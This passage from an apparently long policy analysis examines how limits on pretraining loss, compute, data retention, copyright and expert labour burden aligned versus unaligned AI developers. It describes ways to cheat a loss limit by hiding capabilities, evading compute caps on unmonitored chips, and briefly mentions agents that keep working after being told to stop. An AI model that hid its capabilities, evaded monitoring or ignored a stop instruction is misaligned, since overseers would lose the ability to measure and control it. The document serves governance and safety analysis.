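where p is the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L, so with natural logarithms a loss of 0.99 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

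On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on internal code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks the pretraining advances needed to get there could come as early as 2027. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

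A limit on how low pretraining loss may go burdens aligned designs less than most limits would, because it leaves compute uncapped. A developer whose method adds 20% to pretraining compute can pay for the extra and reach the same loss as its competitor. A developer could even train a weight-sparse model with a thousand times the usual compute, if anyone would pay for it. The limit weighs more on an aligned design only if alignment training removes ability after pretraining. The developer then can't make up for the lost ability with a better base model, and has to use more post-training or inference.

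The limit may even lower the alignment tax, since better pretraining tends to make models harder to monitor. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects current methods of alignment auditing to get worse as losses fall further. Holding loss steady would encourage developers to improve models' abilities through long written reasoning, which gives monitors more to read.

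Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disagrees about where a limit on loss would lead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but one with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". Summarising Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that developers could also use the time to find better training methods.

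OpenAI's models support this objection. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index that Kaplan used. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would therefore have stopped little of what OpenAI achieved in that time. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict more now.

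Losses reported by different developers are not directly comparable. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model reads a passage as 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, and another reads it as 320 tokens with a loss of 0.625 each. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well, but only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70 per token. Measuring each model's total loss per character on the same text would fix both problems.

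Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. A subtler cheat would be to give a probability of e^−60 to one token in every 1,000, which would raise the model's average loss by about 0.06, enough to turn 0.70 into 0.76. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and code, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden capabilities.

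Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they see a limit on loss as a standard that developers could later extend. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted the build-up of better algorithms that companies discover but don't use.

### Do caps punish safety or ease the race?

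The objection that compute caps penalize safety holds when a cap is binding and counts the compute used for alignment. The aligned developer then can't buy more compute to replace what alignment uses, so its model is less capable. But if alignment adds a proportional overhead, the ratio of the aligned developer's usable compute to its competitor's is no worse than if both had the same budget in an open market. The cap hurts the aligned developer by preventing it from having a larger budget than its competitor, and by making fixed compute needs, such as experiments, a larger share of its total.

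Supporters of caps reply that the race between developers is what makes the alignment tax unaffordable. The rule for converting overheads into months also works backwards. An aligned developer that needs d extra months before release faces a competitor whose compute has meanwhile grown by a factor of

g^(d/12).

InstructGPT took about nine months to align. If compute grows fourfold a year, a competitor that skipped this work would have 2.8 times as much compute by the end. If it grows 1.5 times a year, the competitor would have only 1.4 times as much. A two-week pause to install a monitor would give the competitor 6% more compute at the faster rate and under 2% more at the slower one. Caps on compute thus reduce how far a developer falls behind by spending time on alignment, but they also make it harder to spare compute for that work.

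According to The Rupture Brief, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A shared cap would have imposed a similar pause on OpenAI's rivals and removed much of that disadvantage.

Some rules go further and make the unaligned competitor bear part of the alignment tax. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. No company could then gain ground by skipping safety research, and capability research would get at most 5%. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would slow it to about a third of its former pace. The minimum share would not equalise the compute used to run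 safeguards, such as a monitor on every agent, unless that compute counted towards it.

For an overhead of around 20%, the reply seems stronger than the objection, at least if all serious competitors obey the limits. The direct loss equals 1.6 months of growth at today's pace, and a year of delay for everyone would give developers several times that long for alignment work they would otherwise have to rush. The objection is stronger for a design that needs 100 times the compute. A year of delay does little to close a gap of 3.3 years, so the developer would need either a rule that treats its design differently or a version of the design that needs much less compute.

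### Competitors who evade the cap

If a competitor ignores the cap, most of an aligned company's disadvantage comes from obeying the cap, which also holds back unaligned companies that obey it. Suppose the competitor has four times the compute that the cap allows. An unaligned company that obeys the cap has 25% as much compute as the competitor, and an aligned one with a 20% overhead effectively has 21%. The cap puts both a year behind, and alignment adds 1.6 months for the aligned one. But a company already a year behind may find even a small extra delay hard to accept, so evasion also weakens its incentive to align its designs.

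The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped making progress, the rival would need about a year to catch up. A 20% overhead on all compute would use up a fifth to two-fifths of the current lead, while a weight-sparse design would use it up several times over.

Lifland argues that a company can break almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before companies use new models internally. Most other limits would therefore first require verified accounts of all compute.

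Better algorithms make this harder, because dangerous work may need fewer chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, and 1,000 could perform 10²⁵ in the same time. backslashN worries that many proposed agreements assume governments can find and monitor every cluster large enough to matter. Judging by Anthropic's figure, governments may soon need to monitor much smaller clusters, if they don't already.

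A competitor can also obey a limit for a while and then stop. A company that had cut capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute could restore the old share at once and multiply its research compute by 3.4, equal to ten months of growth. Under a loss limit, it could start using all the algorithms it had discovered in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues add that others could steal those algorithms and gain from progress that the obedient developers had made but not used.

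## Which limits on data and human labour would weigh more on aligned designs?

Limits on keeping customers' records and on expert time weigh more on aligned designs than limits on training text do. Aligned and unaligned developers both need text for pretraining, but only the aligned developer needs customer transcripts to look for misbehaviour. It also relies more on experts to judge work that no program can score. As with compute, the burden also depends on whether the limit restricts the developer in practice and whether the developer has a substitute.

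### Copyright and licences for training text

Copyright mainly affects pretraining, which can use trillions of tokens of other people's writing. Alignment data is small by comparison, and developers usually generate it with a model or pay people to write it. The 300 million tokens of documents about Claude's constitution would be 0.03% of a trillion-token pretraining set.

American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), a judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited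 AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the June 2025 ruling and one on Meta the same month depended on the facts of each case. In New York, the defendants in a large case against OpenAI have asked for judgment without a trial, and the Copyright Alliance (2026) opposed the request in an October brief.

EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owners opt out by machine-readable means, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's top court, concluded that this exception generally covers the training of language models. Such opinions do not bind the judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Szpunar also described some of his views on hypothetical matters, which include training,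 as provisional (*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

If these rules became stricter, both developers would lose the same text. The one building the aligned model would be slightly worse off if it also removed harmful documents before pretraining. With the filter in *Alignment Pretraining*, it would need about 10% more lawful text to end up with as much as the other developer, unless it repeated documents.

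Small, specialised datasets can also infringe copyright. In September 2026, a court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company, in the first American appeal over AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how ROSS's contractors produced about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that they graded from "great" to "irrelevant". These grades resemble the preference judgements that developers use in RLHF. The contractors had based many questions on summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal database, and the court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of those summaries. ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

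The ruling is limited, since ROSS's system generated no text and competed directly with Westlaw. The contractors could also have avoided the problem by writing their questions from ten million freely available court opinions. A developer that commissions expert judgements should check what its experts copy, but an unaligned competitor that buys expert data to improve its model's abilities has to do the same.

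### What a monitor can check without keeping records

Privacy rules are a bigger problem for alignment because monitoring and investigation depend on transcripts. Many businesses buy AI services only if the provider deletes their prompts and the model's answers right after processing them, an arrangement called zero data retention.

Under such a contract, a provider can still run probes and classifiers while the model works, and block a dangerous action before it happens. But the provider has trouble seeing patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through.

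Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless requests and 5% of requests from an attacker who tries to look ordinary. If the provider acted on any single flag, it would act against 87% of ordinary users within 200 requests. If it waited until a user had seven flags, it would act against 88% of attackers within 200 requests but only 0.4% of ordinary users, assuming that flags are independent.

This check needs only a running count, so the provider could delete the text. A count is much less useful when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts, or when someone has to find out what an agent did.

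### OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms

Both companies are introducing systems that check stored records automatically without letting the provider's staff read them. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The terms for business customers in November 2026 were as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
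|---|---|---|
| Default | Keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days |
| Zero retention | By approval, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers | Temporary, for eligible customers' internal use of Fable models |
| Storage for automated checks across requests | Customer's own storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
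| Who investigates an alert | Customer, while OpenAI receives only a limited signal | Customer |

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its earlier checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. The new system looks across related interactions and gives OpenAI only the type and severity of the activity it finds. OpenAI's staff still review images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse, even under zero retention. OpenAI can also keep flagged content from certain models and let people read it to investigate or prevent severe risks, if it tells the customer in advance.

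Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to version 5.2 of both. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems review the records, and approved staff can read them only through a controlled process that logs every access. Anthropic's live classifiers still check customers that have zero retention.

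These new systems limit who can read the text, but software still has to decrypt and read it. So a customer whose rules forbid any later processing of its records would still have to rely on live checks.

### Where the cost of privacy falls

Storing transcripts costs almost nothing. A business that exchanges a billion tokens a day with a model produces about 4 gigabytes of text. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of it would cost about $2.40 a month. Having Fable 5.2 read a billion tokens once costs $8,000.

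The larger cost is lost business. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that its data retention policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Less than three months after the policy took effect, Anthropic eased it because businesses had found it hard to use its best models with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A competitor that skipped checks across requests could offer zero retention from the start, without building any of these systems.

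Privacy protection also moves some of the labour to customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that alerts go directly to the customer's own staff, who may already have clearance to read privileged or confidential material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must staff the alert queue. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time employees. If alerts were rare, one such team at the provider might cover 100 customers, who would need about 420 employees in total to cover their own alerts. The difference is smaller for a bank that already has a security team on duty.

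Short retention harms investigations most. If an undetected incident had the same chance of being discovered each day, and discovery took 60 days on average, a 30-day log would still hold the first record of the incident in only 39% of cases. Anthropic's exemption for flagged records helps only if its systems flagged the incident at the time.

Zero retention also makes limits on compute harder to enforce. Under the scheme Dean and Larsen propose, companies would log transcripts only for traffic without zero retention. For zero-retention traffic, an auditor would know how much compute a customer had used but not what it was used for, so a company could more easily hide capability research by doing it through a customer account.

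Still, much of the monitoring for alignment falls outside these limits. The records that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own agents, so no customer had a claim to privacy. OpenAI's 20% overhead also comes largely from internal research. Customer records mostly help to catch misuse by people, which is not part of the alignment tax. But OpenAI also mentions agents that keep working after a user tells them to stop. Privacy limits will weigh more on aligned designs as customers give more work to agents.

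### Pay and health standards for data workers

Higher wages for ordinary labelling would affect both developers, because most human feedback makes models more useful. They would also be affordable. Doubling the crowdworkers' price for the 377,700 comparisons discussed earlier would add $491,000, less than Anthropic spends on safety compute in three hours, according to the estimate above.

Health standards for workers would weigh more on aligned designs because safety work requires people to read the most disturbing material. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for harmful text. An unaligned competitor could skip this work. If a rule halved the hours a person could spend on such material each day, the aligned developer would have to recruit, train and support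 twice as many people to finish in the same time.

AI feedback avoids much of this burden, although people may still have to write harmful prompts and compare the finished models. A strict health standard would therefore give developers another reason to replace people with AI judges, even when the AI judges are worse than people.

### A shortage of experts

Developers of aligned and unaligned systems both need experts, but those building unaligned systems can often use them more efficiently. If a mathematician writes a problem with a known answer, a program can score any number of attempts at it, so one hour of expert work supports a great deal of reinforcement learning. No program can check whether a long legal argument is subtly misleading or a safety study hides a flaw, so a person has to judge each new case.

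The supply of experts in large professions seems to respond to money. Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. About 140 lawyers could make a million comparisons in a year, which would be expensive but possible.

Offering more money adds less expert labour in a small field. If only 200 people could judge a certain kind of research, and each could spare five hours a week, they would provide 52,000 hours a year. At one eight-hour day per paper, they could review 6,500 papers a year, and higher pay would mainly move their time from one developer to another. AI agents could write that many papers in far less time. The people best able to judge alignment research are also the people who do it, so the time they spend reviewing slows the research.

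### Rules that require human review

A rule that requires human review whether or not a system is aligned narrows the gap between the two developers, since the developer of the unaligned system must pay for reviewers too. For example, the EU's AI Act generally forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two people have separately verified it.

A rule tied to alerts has the opposite effect. If the law required a person to read everything a monitor flagged, Anthropic would need more than 400 reviewers for the 100,000 transcripts its systems flag each week, while a company without a monitor would need none. The rule would also reward developers for making their monitors less sensitive. Requiring review of a fixed share of all agent activity would avoid this, though reviewers would spend most of their time reading harmless activity.

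### If expert hours were capped

Methods that need less human judgement make a cap on hours of human labour less restrictive, but only if people can still recognise the AI's mistakes. If a developer has 1,000 hours of lawyers' time and each comparison of two legal arguments takes 15 minutes, the lawyers can make 4,000 comparisons.

Alternatively, an AI judge compares the arguments, and a second model criticises the verdict and points to the passages that matter. The lawyer reads only those passages and accepts or overturns the verdict in three minutes, so the same hours cover 20,000 judgements. At about 70 cents for each verdict and its critique, the compute would cost $14,000, while the lawyers would cost $400,000 either way.

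Assume that the AI judge is right 80% of the time, and that lawyers who read everything are right 90% of the time. Lawyers who only check verdicts wrongly overturn 2% of the correct ones and catch a share c of the wrong ones. The final accuracy is then

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × c.

| Use of 1,000 hours | Judgements | Accuracy | AI mistakes left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | 4,000 | 90% | None |
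| Checking, with c = 60% | 20,000 | 90.4% | 8% |
| Checking, with c = 20% | 20,000 | 82.4% | 16% |

With c at 60%, the developer gets five times as many judgements of about the same accuracy. These judgements may still be worse for training, because having more of them averages out random human mistakes but not the AI mistakes that checkers miss, which tend to be convincing. With c at 20%, nearly one judgement in six contains such a mistake, and checking more verdicts would not lower that share.

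In experiments on debate, people often misjudged unfamiliar topics even after hearing both sides, which suggests that c could be low. Lawyers know their own field, but the faster method saves time by showing them less of the evidence.

A developer could measure c by spending 200 hours reading 800 of the checked cases in full. About 160 of them would contain a wrong AI verdict, enough to estimate c to within about 8 percentage points if the full readings were reliable. The remaining 800 hours would still give 16,000 checked judgements.

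Suppose a cap allows each developer 10,000 expert hours for all purposes, and alignment needs 4,000 judgements. Direct labelling would use 10% of the hours, and checking would use 2%. The competitor could use the same technique to get more ability data from its hours, but the aligned developer would still have 98% as much ability data as the competitor, instead of 90%. The benefit would disappear if more capable models needed five times as many alignment judgements, or if a law required reviewers to read every case in full.

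### Training on another model's output

AI labels can replace human labour only if the developer is allowed to train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models. These bans are mainly meant to stop rivals from copying the models' abilities, but they can also cover preference labels, model-written refusals and synthetic documents about good behaviour.

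The largest developers lose little because they can use their own models, as Anthropic does with Claude. A smaller developer may have no model that is good enough, or may want another company's model as a judge because models tend to rate their own answers more highly. An open model can sometimes be used instead, if its licence permits such training.

Small sets of alignment data also have other substitutes. At the speed and wage assumed earlier, people could write 3 million tokens of advice in 4,500 hours for about $200,000. The 300 million tokens of constitutional documents would take 100 times as long, which no cap on labour would allow. Xie and colleagues found that using the model's own words can even be an advantage for refusals.

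An effective ban on training on another model's outputs would probably weigh less on an aligned design than on an unaligned competitor that copies a stronger model's abilities, because the competitor could not gain those abilities by writing its own examples. Enforcement could reverse this, because a safety team that publishes its dataset and names the model that wrote it is easier to catch than a company that copies in secret. Exempting published safety data would remove much of that difference, provided the data did not also teach the abilities the ban protects.
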